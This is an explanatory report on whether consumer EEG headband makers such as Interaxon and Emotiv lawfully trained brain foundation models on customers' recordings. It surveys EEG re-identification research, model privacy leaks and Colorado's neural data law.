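# Neural data privacy law and the training of AI on consumer EEG recordings

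## What Science reported about brainwave headsets and AI training

Neural data is information produced by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. For most of the past century, hospitals and research laboratories collected nearly all of it, under rules on medical confidentiality and research ethics. Since about 2010, a consumer industry has grown up selling headbands and headsets that record brain activity at home, and each company's privacy policy largely determines what happens to the recordings. In November 2026, the journal *Science* reported that several of these companies had trained AI models on customers' recordings without disclosing it in their policies. Whether they broke the law depends on where the customer lives. Privacy statutes in Colorado and California explicitly cover neural data, and Chile's constitution explicitly covers brain activity, while regulators in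 Europe and Canada rely mainly on general personal data laws.

### What a headband records

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. Each electrode picks up the summed voltage of large groups of neurons, and the output is one wavy line, or channel, per electrode. Neurologists search these lines for the sharp discharges of a seizure, and sleep specialists use them to tell deep sleep from dreaming.

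For a clinical EEG, a technician usually attaches about twenty electrodes to the scalp with conductive gel. The Muse headband, which the Toronto company Interaxon sells for sleep and meditation, has four, two on the forehead and two behind the ears. *BrainCodes* (2026), a paper that tests EEG models on the Muse, gives their positions as AF7, AF8, TP9 and TP10. Such headbands use dry electrodes, which need no gel. According to the *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, a study of 271 firms by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), consumer brands adopted dry electrodes in 2007, accepting fewer channels and a less faithful signal to make the product wearable. Makers that avoid medical claims generally don't have to meet the safety and efficacy rules for medical devices. CFG counted 153 firms with non-medical products, nearly 64% of which rely on EEG.

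A headband records less detail than a clinical EEG, but its longer recordings partly make up for that. A routine clinical EEG takes about an hour at most, while a customer who wears a headband for seven hours of sleep a night records about 2,500 hours in a year. Many sleep headbands also log pulse, blood oxygen, movement and skin temperature, according to *eegFloss* (2025), a paper on software for cleaning up sleep recordings.

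### How a brain foundation model learns

Until recently, most AI models for EEG performed a single task. To build a seizure detector, for example, developers collected recordings, had specialists label each segment "seizure" or "non-seizure", and trained a model to reproduce the labels. According to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), this process is slow because an expert may spend days on a recording to extract seconds or minutes of relevant activity, and each new task needs new labels.

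A brain foundation model is an AI model trained on many people's brain recordings to learn general patterns that can then serve many tasks. Its initial training needs no labels for what the signals mean. One example is the academic model LaBraM, described in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*. (Emotiv, a maker of EEG headsets, also uses the name "Large Brain Model", for a different system.) LaBraM's developers first cut each channel of the recordings into short patches. One neural network converts every patch into a compact code, turning a long voltage trace into something closer to a string of letters. The developers then hide some of the patches, and a second network predicts the missing codes from the remaining patches. Software compares each prediction with the true code and adjusts the second network's weights, the numbers that determine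 its output, to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights capture statistical patterns in how brain signals usually behave.

Developers then adapt the model to a particular task with a small labelled set. Hanley and colleagues cite BrainWave, a model trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings, which needed only five labelled examples to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. By comparison, they say a traditional epilepsy detector is trained on roughly 80 hours of recordings.

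Headband recordings are harder to use because jaw movements and poor contact with the scalp add noise. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slow progress of EEG models generally to the variety of devices and electrode layouts. *BrainCodes* reports a test of several foundation models on Muse recordings of people imagining movements, in which its own model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.589 and the best rival reached 0.508. On a second Muse task, the differences between the leading models were smaller than the noise in the results. Foundation models can therefore use recordings from the Muse's four channels, but the results so far are fairly modest.

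A model's weights keep the result of training even if a customer's recording is later deleted, which matters for every law in question. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, calls removing the influence of such data after training "extremely difficult".

### The findings

*Science* spent a year on the investigation and worked with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, the reporters found that consumer companies had accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG and that several were building brain foundation models from it.

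Interaxon is the best-documented case. Bradbury reports that the company trained a model on about 50,000 hours of Muse users' recordings after removing names and email addresses. Its privacy policy did not explicitly disclose the training. Nadia Kumentas, the company's chief marketing officer, told *Science*, "We agree users should be explicitly informed," and the company amended the policy.

Muse had announced its "Foundational Brain Model" in a press release on 3 June 2025, about seventeen months before the *Science* article, and credited it to a dataset of over 1 billion minutes from more than 16 million sessions. Interaxon staff also gave a research talk, *Neural Representation Learning in the Wild*, on large-scale self-supervised learning, the label-free method described above. A billion minutes is nearly 17 million hours, so the 50,000 hours that *Science* reported would be about 0.3%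 of the collection. Both figures can be correct if the company trained on only a selection of the data. But the document customers had accepted did not tell them about the training, and a press release aimed at researchers and business partners is a poor substitute for that notice.

Emotiv's case is less clear-cut. Writing for the Taiwanese site DQ, 許 (2026) reported in *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* that the company trained its Large Brain Model on recordings from users of its higher-end devices, and changed its policy under pressure from the investigation. Emotiv calls the model Axon on its website and lists "explicit consent models" among its principles. Its chief executive had written publicly about a foundation model well before the article appeared. In *A New Era of Neurotechnology*, Le (2025) reported a year of progress on one and wrote that Emotiv had given users "the opportunity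 to share their data", de-identified, for a global dataset. If customers really had such a choice, Emotiv's position is better than Interaxon's, but much would depend on the wording of the offer, since agreeing to help research is different from agreeing to help build a commercial model. Hanley and colleagues report that Emotiv trained a foundation model on its own data combined with the Temple University Hospital corpus, a public archive of clinical EEG.

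*Science* also reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) and Bradbury give the same results:

- Six companies explicitly ruled out selling users' brain data.
- More than two-thirds allowed the data to pass to a new owner if another company acquired them.
- Eleven had a privacy policy that covered only visitors to their website.
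- Four had no privacy policy at all.

The 51 companies that made no promise against selling data do not necessarily sell it, and a clause on acquisitions is standard in privacy policies of every kind. The last two figures seem more important legally. Fifteen companies, more than a quarter, had published nothing that governed the brain recordings themselves. None of the four figures measures how many of the 57 companies train AI models.

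*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, April 2024), an earlier survey for the Neurorights Foundation, a New York non-profit, examined the privacy practices of 30 consumer companies. According to Tech Times UK, it found that 29 of the 30 appeared to have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Two-thirds could share data with third parties, according to *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). The foundation does advocacy as well as research, and had lobbied for Colorado's neural data law, according to Genser's interview in Science Friday's *New Products Collect Data From Your Brain. Where Does It Go?* (2024). The two reviews cannot show a trend because they covered different companies and counted different things, but both found that most firms kept wide freedom over the recordings. The 2024 survey came out more than two years before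 Interaxon changed its policy.

### Why companies want the recordings

Developers of language models could collect text from the public internet, but no comparable store of brain recordings exists. Hanley and colleagues report that models trained on such recordings keep improving as the training sets grow. A company with a popular headband therefore owns a dataset that would be slow and expensive for competitors to build. After an earlier study with Muse data, Allison Sekuler, a neuroscientist at McMaster University, told ScienceBlog that a laboratory might test three people on a good day, while the headband had let her team test 6,000.

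Piramidal, an AI start-up, and the Cleveland Clinic used more than 4 million hours of EEG to develop a system that identified 90% of seizures in a preliminary study, according to 許. The clinic is piloting the model to assist neurologists in intensive care. This is a real medical benefit, though the detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. The training set was about 80 times the size of Interaxon's, and nobody has shown that Interaxon's model can detect seizures, as Tech Times UK points out.

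Home recordings can follow the same person over months or years, and hospital archives mostly lack such data. Donoghue, of the sleep-EEG company Beacon Biosignals, told MIT News that if a patient screened for sleep apnoea develops Parkinson's disease years later, the old recording can be used to study the disease before its symptoms appeared. This potential has also attracted investors. The Israeli start-up Hemispheric raised $52 million for an EEG foundation model, according to Ynetnews' *The Israeli startup that cracked the brain’s code with AI*. The same potential causes unease, because a recording that someone made to check on their sleep might later reveal an illness they did not know they had.

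### The legal vocabulary

Privacy laws place most of their duties on the *controller*, the company or body that decides why and how to use personal data. Interaxon is the controller for Muse recordings. The laws also give extra protection to *sensitive data*, such as health information. The EU and the UK call this special category data. The laws differ in what they count as neural data, and some do not use the term.

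*Secondary use* means using data for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for. If a company collects a night's EEG to produce a sleep report, training a foundation model on that recording is almost certainly a secondary use. Laws mainly control secondary use through *opt-in* rules, which bar it until the person agrees, or *opt-out* rules, which allow it until the person objects. Most customers never change a default setting, so this choice often decides how much data a company ends up with.

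Three further terms describe data without a name on it, and companies often fail to distinguish between them. *De-identified data* has had names and other direct identifiers removed, but whether a law still covers it depends on that law's test. *Pseudonymised data* can be tied to a person only with additional information that the holder keeps separately, such as a list matching code numbers to accounts. *Anonymous data* can no longer reasonably be tied to anyone, so it falls outside data protection law. Researchers have identified people from EEG alone in some experiments, so it is uncertain which category a recording without a name belongs to.

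*Model deletion*, the only remedy that affects a model's weights, is a regulator's order to destroy an AI model because a company trained it on unlawfully obtained or used data.

### The headband example

Laws are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. In the headband example, a customer wears the device to bed for a year. The company's privacy policy does not mention AI training. The company removes the customer's name and email address from the recordings, trains a brain foundation model on them, and later amends the policy. The example follows reporting on the Interaxon case where it exists, and the remaining details are assumptions.

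| Fact in the example | Basis |
|---|---|
| A Canadian company sells a sleep headband abroad | Reported of Interaxon |
| An adult customer opens an account, accepts the policy and records every night of 2024 | Assumed |
| The policy covers sleep reports and the running of the account, with nothing on AI training | Missing disclosure reported; the rest of the wording assumed |
| The company strips names and email addresses and trains a brain foundation model | Reported |
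| The original recordings stay in the customer's account | Assumed |
| Training starts in spring 2025, and the company trains newer versions on the same recordings until autumn 2026 | Assumed; Muse's release shows only that a model existed by 3 June 2025 |
| The company amends the policy in autumn 2026 and keeps the model | Amendment reported; its month and the fate of the model assumed |

The training dates matter because several of the laws took effect between 2024 and 2026, so the same act may be lawful in one month and unlawful in another. The example also assumes a narrow policy. A real policy with a broad phrase about "improving our services" would give the company a stronger argument. The example does not specify the company's revenue or its number of local customers, on which some statutes depend, and it does not establish whether Interaxon or Emotiv broke the law.

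Five questions go to each law:

1. Does the law reach the company, given where it is, how large it is and what it sells?
2. Does the law's definition of protected data cover an EEG recording?
3. Was training the model a permitted use, given what the company had told the customer and what the customer had agreed to?
4. Does removing the name and email address exempt the recording?
5. Who can enforce the law, and can they obtain money, deletion of the recordings or deletion of the model?

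## Whether a brainwave recording can be made anonymous

Most privacy laws exempt data that nobody can tie to a person, so they may not apply to EEG recordings once Interaxon has removed the names and email addresses. Whether they apply depends largely on how easily someone could identify a person from the recording alone.

### How EEG identifies a person

Research on differences between people's EEG goes back to the 1960s, according to *The Time-Robustness Analysis of Individual Identification Based on Resting-State EEG*, and later work linked the signals to genes. Many of the differences appear in the power spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency. For example, people relaxing with their eyes closed produce alpha waves of roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second, which are much stronger in some people than in others. The survey *Brain Signal for Secure EEG Biometric Authentication*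 also lists entropy (how irregular the signal is) and functional connectivity (how closely the signals at different electrodes rise and fall together).

Software turns a recording into a list of numbers describing such features, then compares it with lists made from stored recordings. In *identification*, it searches a group for the closest match. In *verification*, the person claims an identity, as when logging in to an account, and the software checks only that person's stored profile. It accepts the claim if the similarity passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software reject fewer genuine users but accept more strangers. Researchers often report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common.

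Someone holding an unlabelled recording has no claimed name to verify, so the main privacy risk is identification. Verification results still help measure this risk, because searching a database amounts to running one verification check per customer.

### Experiments on small and large groups

Tech Times UK's coverage of the Interaxon case relied on a small 2018 study from Korea University, which identified 17 people from resting EEG with a mean accuracy of 88.4%. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time, so the signals carried information about identity. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists other early results, including 49% to 85% for 40 people in 2001 and 98.96% for 102 people imagining speech in 2010. According to the survey, performance can decline within days of the first recording.

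Recordings from a single session share the same electrode positions and background noise, so software may learn to recognise the session as well as the person. This affects *MusicID* (Sooriyaarachchi, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020), the one experiment here that identified people with a Muse. The researchers recorded 20 volunteers listening to music with their eyes closed, in at least two sessions a week or more apart. The software picked the right person more than 98% of the time. However, the researchers trained it on 80% of the samples from each session and tested it on the rest, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise someone on a new day. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 80% when they trained on one song and tested on another.

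In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) tested whether people could be identified across separate recording sessions. They used public laboratory recordings of 54 people imagining movements, made with 20 electrodes. After training on one labelled session, their best method correctly identified the person in 90.8% of the short recordings from another session, compared with 1.9% for guessing. This is strong evidence that people remain identifiable from their EEG from one session to the next, at least in a laboratory.

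The largest of these experiments, reported in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025), used 6,007 sessions from 345 people doing memory tasks in medical-grade headsets. The team trained its software on 230 of these people and tested it on another 100, using one second of signal per check. The equal error rate was 10.3% overall, 6.7% when the recordings were a day apart, and 14.3% when they were a year apart.

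Fallahi and colleagues also ran the test using only the channels at the Muse 2's four electrode positions, and the error rate rose to 18.2%. It fell to 6.4% when the software had two earlier sessions to compare against, four seconds of signal and a shorter gap between recordings. Recordings from four electrodes therefore still contain a good deal of identifying information. But the data came from medical-grade sensors, and the error rate would probably be higher with a real headband that uses dry electrodes.

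Matching across devices was sometimes much harder. The error rate was about 12.5% between two similar laboratory headsets, but it reached 39% to 44% between one of them and a headset of a different make. The researchers attributed the higher rate to having few people in the training data who had worn both. Linking a Muse recording to the same person's hospital EEG may be difficult for a similar reason.

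None of these identification experiments tested a real headband on sleeping customers across different nights. A year of sleep recordings gives an attacker far more data than a few seconds recorded in a laboratory. In Fallahi's tests, longer recordings from the same session helped only up to a point, with 32 seconds reducing the error rate to 4.6%. Recordings from many nights might help an attacker more, because the headband sits slightly differently each time.

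### Searching 100,000 customers

Suppose someone has one unlabelled recording and wants to find its owner among 100,000 customers. If the software wrongly matches 1% of strangers, the search returns about 1,000 wrong people (100,000 × 0.01). A stricter threshold shortens the list but is more likely to exclude the right customer. The table combines this arithmetic with the miss rates that Fallahi and colleagues measured using the full set of electrodes.

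| False-match rate | Wrong matches among 100,000 | Right person missed, using 1 second and one earlier session | Right person missed, using 16 seconds and two earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 43% | 10% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 67% | 16% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 81% | 20% |

Even in the best case, the list of matches would include about ten wrong names and have a one-in-five chance of omitting the right one. The miss rates are averages over people who differed widely, so some customers would be much easier to find than others.

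High accuracy in a small group is weak evidence of high accuracy in a large database, because a larger population contains more people who happen to resemble each other. One of the methods that Muhaimin and Nagarajan tested identified 87% of recordings among 9 people but only 66% among 54. The same problem occurs with heart recordings. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), which uses recordings from 20,000 people, notes that accuracies above 95% in earlier research usually came from groups of a few dozen or a few hundred.

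MRI brain scans provide a third comparison. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of how accurately scans can be matched to photographs after software has removed the face from the scan. The estimated accuracy was 9.6% with 157 candidates and 0.03% with 865,000. The second figure is still about 260 times better than guessing.

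### What else is attached to the recording

A list of 1,000 possible owners rules out 99% of the customers, and other information can narrow it further. Pernet and colleagues call this a *linkage attack*, in which someone combines a nameless dataset with an outside source that shares some of its details. Their example is a brain-scan dataset that includes age and postcode, which an attacker could compare with voter records.

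Headband recordings can carry more revealing details than these:

- An account number leads straight to the customer for anyone who has the account list.
- A device serial number does the same for anyone who has the sales or registration records.
- Timestamps show when the customer went to bed and got up, and after a year that pattern may be unique. A phone or smartwatch may have logged the same nights under the customer's name.

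Press accounts do not say whether Interaxon removed metadata such as timestamps and time zone. If those details cut 100,000 candidates to 200, a 1% false-match rate would leave only about two wrong people, so even weak brainwave matching can be enough to identify someone.

Pernet and colleagues nevertheless rated the risk from the signal itself as low. Their group of imaging researchers scored 34 types of brain data from 1 to 5, first individually and then in discussion. Raw EEG scored 2 for the likelihood of re-identification and 3 for singling out, which means distinguishing one person from others without necessarily naming them. The power spectrum scored higher, at 2.5 and 4. The group classed EEG as "distinctive", partly because blinks and muscle activity also differ between people. They considered re-identification unlikely because few public databases link brain recordings to names.

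That reasoning is sound for a university that publishes research data, but much weaker for a headband company, which holds such a database. In the headband example, the original recordings stay in the customer's account. The company could compare the nameless training copy with the originals and find the same waveform, without any biometric software. A company that buys the business or a thief who obtains both sets of files could do the same. The scores also cover only the signal, not timestamps or demographic details, and they are expert judgements rather than measured rates.

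### Disguising the signal

Removing labels leaves the brain signal unchanged, so some researchers alter the signal as well. Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, tested one way of doing this at the University of South-Eastern Norway. They took 122 clinical recordings from 17 patients, made with about 33 channels, and reduced each patient's data to 363 numbers. They then added random noise using a method called *differential privacy*, which requires enough noise that replacing one patient's data with another's would barely change the odds of any given result.

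Noise on that scale destroyed most of the information. Even at the weakest privacy setting, the correlation between the original numbers and those altered by the main method was only 0.07. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect epilepsy. On the original data, it correctly classified 3 of the 5 patients with epilepsy and 9 of the 12 without, which was no more accurate overall than labelling all 17 epilepsy-free. After the main method added noise at a moderate setting, the classifier labelled all 17 as having epilepsy.

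Tech Times UK and Bradbury both cite Sadiq and Toorani's paper in their coverage of Interaxon to support the view that removing names may not be enough. The paper starts from the premise that conventional anonymisation is often insufficient. Sadiq and Toorani did not try to re-identify anyone and left such tests to future work. Their evidence concerns the drawbacks of strong protection and comes from a very small group of patients.

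Anonymisation methods designed around one task lose less of the data's usefulness. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, trained a neural network to rewrite EEG so that software could still score sleep stages but was much worse at identifying the sleeper. Muhaimin and Nagarajan adjusted each person's signals to match the statistics of the group. In their 54-person dataset, the best attack's success rate at identifying people fell from 90.8% to 9.9%, while accuracy at decoding imagined movements dropped by 2.1 percentage points. The other four attacks fell below 4%, but the best one stayed well above chance, and an attack they didn't try might do better.

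These methods can discard a lot of information because the developer knows which task the remaining data must support. A foundation model may be used for tasks that nobody has chosen yet, so it is harder to tell which features are safe to remove.

### What a recording reveals about health

A recording can also reveal something about a person whose name is already known, or help an attacker identify someone whose name is not. Scalp EEG can show general states such as alertness, tiredness and anxiety, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, and companies already sell headsets that score some of these states in real time.

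Age is one of the few traits that researchers have tried to infer from consumer EEG devices. Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues (2024), whose team included Interaxon staff, investigated predicting age from four-channel recordings made at home during sleep and meditation in *Do try this at home*. Kounios, Fleck and colleagues (2024) trained a similar system for Emotiv's EPOC X in *Brain-age estimation with a low-cost EEG-headset*. Both teams were interested in "brain age", the age a person's brain appears to be, as a possible sign of brain health. For a single customer, though, a gap between brain age and actual age may just be a prediction error. Even a rough age estimate would help link a recording to a person, because it rules out many candidates.

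There is less evidence that headband recordings reveal illness or personality. Tech Times UK mentions work at Ben-Gurion University on personality traits and cognitive abilities, and a University of Southern California paper on possible links between EEG and mental health, neurological conditions and past substance use. It says these findings do not establish what Muse recordings reveal. A statistical link across a group can also be too weak to diagnose one person.

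Suppose a company screens 1,000 customers, 10 of whom have epilepsy. A system that performs as the Norwegian epilepsy classifier did on the original data would correctly flag about 6 people and wrongly flag about 250. Hospital systems trained on far more data can do much better, as the Cleveland Clinic's seizure detector suggests, but they work with clinical recordings.

A wrong inference can still hurt someone if an insurer or employer believes it. According to Scientific American, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany fear that laws protecting raw neural data are not enough, because they overlook what companies can infer by combining that data with other digital records. Together, these sources might support conclusions about a person's mental health or political allegiance that the EEG alone could not.

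### Whether a model reveals its training recordings

A trained model is a file of weights and does not contain the recordings as such. It may still give away information about them. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, describes three main risks:

- *Membership inference* tests whether a particular recording was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model handles it unusually well.
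- *Reconstruction* tries to recover the recordings themselves. The versions in the review mostly use the updates that computers exchange when several institutions train a model together, which an outsider would not normally see if one company trained alone.
- *Attribute inference* extracts facts about the people or the dataset.

Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tested embeddings from three brain foundation models, including LaBraM. An embedding is the list of numbers a model produces from a recording. A developer might share embeddings with a partner in the belief that they are safer than raw EEG. Tai recovered information about the power spectrum from them, even for people whose data had not been used to build the attack. An attacker could link an embedding to a person only if they already had labelled samples from the candidates. Tai did not reconstruct any raw recordings.

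These leaks mostly affect people whose recordings someone runs through the finished model. The evidence that models leak their training data is weaker. Tai's membership test scored between 0.50 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also covered only the recordings used to train a small classifier added on top of each foundation model, not the much larger set used to train the foundation model itself.

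The closest evidence on that larger set comes from heart recordings. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Rahmani and Firouzi, 2026) tested whether an outsider could tell that a person's recordings had been used in a model's initial training. It concluded that withholding the raw signals and diagnostic labels does not guarantee that participation stays secret. EEG models trained by similar methods may have the same weakness, but heart signals are a different kind of data.

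Nobody has reported such an attack on Interaxon's model. A successful membership test on it would reveal little, mainly that someone had used a Muse, whereas one on a hospital's model could reveal that someone had been a patient. The risk also depends on how many people supplied the 50,000 hours, because models tend to retain more about individuals whose recordings make up a large share of the training data. The hours could have come from twenty customers who each wore the headband every night for a year, or from many thousands who each recorded a few hours.

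### Removing one person from a trained model

Removing a recording's effect on a model is much harder than deleting the file, because each training step adjusts the weights using one batch of recordings, and the next step starts from the new weights. One customer's recordings therefore influence every later step, including those that use only other people's data, and no separate group of weights holds that customer's contribution.

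Subtracting the changes that a customer's recordings made to a model's weights would not remove their influence, because later changes would have been different without them. The reliable method is to retrain the model from the start without those recordings. Other techniques require less computation and adjust the finished weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. A developer can also prepare for deletion requests by training separate models on separate portions of the data and combining their outputs, so that only one model has to be retrained for each request. This doesn't help a company that has already trained a single model on all its data.

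The company in the headband example keeps training new versions of its model, so it could leave a customer's recordings out of the next one with little extra work. That version would have to start from fresh weights, because the old weights would carry over the recordings' influence. The company would also have to stop using the previous versions.

Retraining a model without the disputed recordings helps less when the complaint covers everyone whose recordings were used. If a company trained a model entirely on recordings from customers it had not informed, excluding those customers would leave no training data. The company would need new permission or different data, and a regulator that wanted to remove the benefit of the original training would have to order the company to delete the model.

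## Colorado's law on biological and neural data

In April 2024, Colorado became the first US state to extend its consumer privacy law to brain recordings. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) includes a finding that neural data "always contains sensitive information that may link the data" to a person, a stronger claim than the experiments on EEG identification support. It is unclear whether an ordinary sleep recording gets any extra protection under the bill, because lawmakers added a few words about "identification purposes" to its definitions while it was going through the House.

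### What the bill added

The bill added new definitions to the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Privacy Act*, a general consumer privacy statute from 2021. The Act requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, such as data revealing a person's religion or health. The bill made "biological data" a new kind of sensitive data and defined two terms:

- *Biological data* comes from technology that processes, measures or analyses a person's "biological, genetic, biochemical, physiological, or neural properties, compositions, or activities", or their body or bodily functions. It must be data that someone has "used or intended to be used" for identification, alone or together with other personal data. A second sentence adds that biological data "includes neural data".
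- *Neural data* is information "generated by the measurement of the activity" of a person's central or peripheral nervous system, if a device can process it or help to process it.

A headband's EEG recording clearly meets the Act's definition of neural data. But the Act's list of sensitive data includes biological data and doesn't mention neural data separately, so neural data gets the extra protection only if it also counts as biological data.

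The bill took effect on 7 August 2024 and applies to any processing from that date. In the headband example, the customer made more than half of the year's recordings before then. The effective date doesn't exempt those recordings, because training is a new act of processing and the company didn't start it until spring 2025.

### How the identification limit got in

Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist in Fort Collins, brought the idea to Representative Cathy Kipp, according to Pluribus News' *Brain wave privacy rights heat up with Colo. vote*. As introduced in January 2024, House Bill 24-1058 covered any data that characterised a person's body or bodily functions, and any information about nervous system activity that a device could process. The bill did not require that the data be used for identification.

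The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on 30 January. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB24-1058* (2024) lists Pauzauskie, the Colorado Medical Society and the Neurorights Foundation among the supporters. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the State Privacy & Security Coalition asked for amendments. The committee then adopted the *House Committee of Reference Amendment*, which limited biological data to data that "could be used" for identification. On 9 February, Kipp proposed the *House Floor Amendment*, which replaced those words with "is used or intended to be used". The House accepted the change by 60 to 2 and passed the bill by 61 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024).

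Kipp's change made a large difference because researchers have identified people from EEG. Under the earlier wording, a headband company would have struggled to argue that its recordings could not be used to identify people. The final wording depends on how the company uses the recordings or plans to use them.

Fortune (2024) attributed the law's limited coverage largely to "Big Tech lobbying". The lobbying records partly support this. Lobbyists for TechNet and Verizon registered in January as seeking amendments, according to FastDemocracy's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024). Meta's lobbyists did not register as seeking amendments until 26 February, after the House had settled the wording, and the Senate then made no changes.

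At the Senate hearing in March, TechNet's Ruthie Barko was still asking for changes, warning that the bill could cover virtual reality headsets, car safety systems and any other device that tracks body movement. The University of Denver and a lobbying group for the state's private universities also asked for amendments. They had a direct interest because the Act applies to non-profit organisations as well as businesses. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB24-1058* (2024) for that day lists the attorney general's Department of Law as a supporter. The Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 0.

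### Two readings of the limit

On the narrow reading, the identification limit applies to neural data too, because neural data is a kind of biological data. Victory (2025) reads the law this way in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum. Victory doubts that the law covers much consumer neural data, since companies don't currently use such data for identification. Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, also describes Colorado's category as limited to identification.

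If this reading is right, the neural provision doesn't protect the customer in the headband example. The company uses the recordings to produce sleep reports and train a model, but it identifies the customer through the account, not the recordings. The provision would apply to a company that let customers log in with their brainwaves.

On the wide reading, all neural data counts as biological data, whatever a company uses it for. The definition of neural data contains no identification limit. The first sentence of the biological data definition already mentions "neural properties", so the second sentence would add almost nothing if the limit applied to it too. Courts usually try to avoid interpretations that make a sentence redundant. The limit would still have a purpose on the wide reading, since it would exclude pulse readings and step counts that nobody uses for identification.

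The bill's opening declaration also supports the wide reading. It lists biological data and neural data as separate additions to sensitive data and applies the limit only to biological data. It also states that consumer neurotechnology operates "without regulation or data protection standards", a problem the law would do little to fix if it excluded sleep and meditation headbands. While the bill was in the Senate, Colorado Senate Democrats' *First-in-the-Nation Neural Data Protections Bill Passes Committee* described it as covering "all biological data, including neural data".

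Law360's *Key Issues Raised by Colorado's Brain Data Privacy Bill* (2024) calls the definitions ambiguous and doesn't choose between the readings. The wide reading fits the bill's text and purpose better. A company could still make a respectable case for the narrow one, mainly because lawmakers deliberately narrowed the definition of biological data and left neural data inside that category. The attorney general, who can make rules under the Act, could remove much of the doubt. California's definition has no identification limit.

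### Sleep recordings as health data

Even on the narrow reading, the recordings might be sensitive because the Act also protects personal data that reveals a mental or physical health condition or diagnosis, whether or not anyone uses it for identification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) states that state privacy laws will generally cover data revealing a mental health condition if it is linkable to a person or device.

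It is difficult to decide when a recording "reveals" a condition. The attorney general's rules extend the word to inferences a company draws from other data and uses to indicate a condition. A headband company would therefore be processing health data if it flagged signs of sleep apnoea, or labelled customers' recordings to build a seizure detector. A report showing how long someone spent in deep sleep doesn't identify a condition, and neither does the initial training of a foundation model, which involves no conclusion about the customer.

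A customer could reply that some recordings contain epileptic discharges that a neurologist would recognise, and that these reveal a condition even if nobody at the company has looked. That argument is reasonable for customers whose recordings show such discharges, but weak for everybody else, and the company couldn't identify those customers without screening everyone's recordings for illness. The case would be easier if a customer had told the app about their insomnia or epilepsy and the company had used those answers in training.

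### Which companies the Act covers

The Act applies to companies that do business in Colorado or target its residents, so a Canadian headband maker can fall within it. The company must also meet one of two size thresholds:

- It processes the personal data of at least 100,000 Colorado consumers in a calendar year.
- It processes the personal data of at least 25,000 and earns revenue, or gets a discount on goods or services, from selling personal data.

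Colorado has about six million residents, so the first threshold is roughly one in sixty of them, a large number of customers for a specialist device. Website visitors may also count if the company tracks them with cookies or similar identifiers.

Mathews writes that Colorado's neural data law applies to companies regardless of their revenue or number of customers. That appears to be a mistake, because House Bill 24-1058 changed only the Act's definitions, not its thresholds for coverage. In Law Week Colorado's *New Colorado Law Protects Consumer Biological and Neural Data* (2024), the privacy lawyer Zoe Argento said the Act was unlikely to apply to smaller companies. Some neurotechnology start-ups are therefore probably exempt, even if their recordings are sensitive.

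### Consent and assessments

If the recordings are sensitive data, the company needs opt-in consent before it processes them. Under the Act and its rules, consent must be a clear affirmative act that is freely given, informed and specific to each purpose. Accepting broad terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated matters doesn't count as consent. Argento thought the standard also ruled out pre-ticked boxes and simple notices. A company generally can't refuse to provide a service because a customer declines, unless the service needs the data.

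The customer in the headband example accepted a policy that never mentioned AI training, so the company had no consent for it. Amending the policy in autumn 2026 doesn't fix this, because consent has to come before the training. The amended policy wouldn't provide consent for later training either, unless customers actively agreed to that use.

In the bill's findings, lawmakers questioned how well consent can work, writing that people who agree to a narrow use of their neural data are "unlikely to be fully aware" of what they are sharing. Law360 suggests that this concern could lead to stricter consent rules for neural data.

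A company that processes sensitive data must also write a *data protection assessment*, which compares the benefits of the processing with its risks to consumers. The attorney general can demand a copy, but the company doesn't have to publish it. An assessment would be useful evidence in an investigation because it should show whether the company considered telling customers about the training.

### Training as a secondary use

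The Act's rule on secondary use covers all personal data, so it applies even if the company wins the argument about identification. A company needs consent to process personal data for a purpose that is neither reasonably necessary to nor compatible with the purposes it originally specified. The rules list factors for judging compatibility, including what an average consumer would expect, how closely the purposes are linked, how the new use might affect the consumer and what safeguards the company has.

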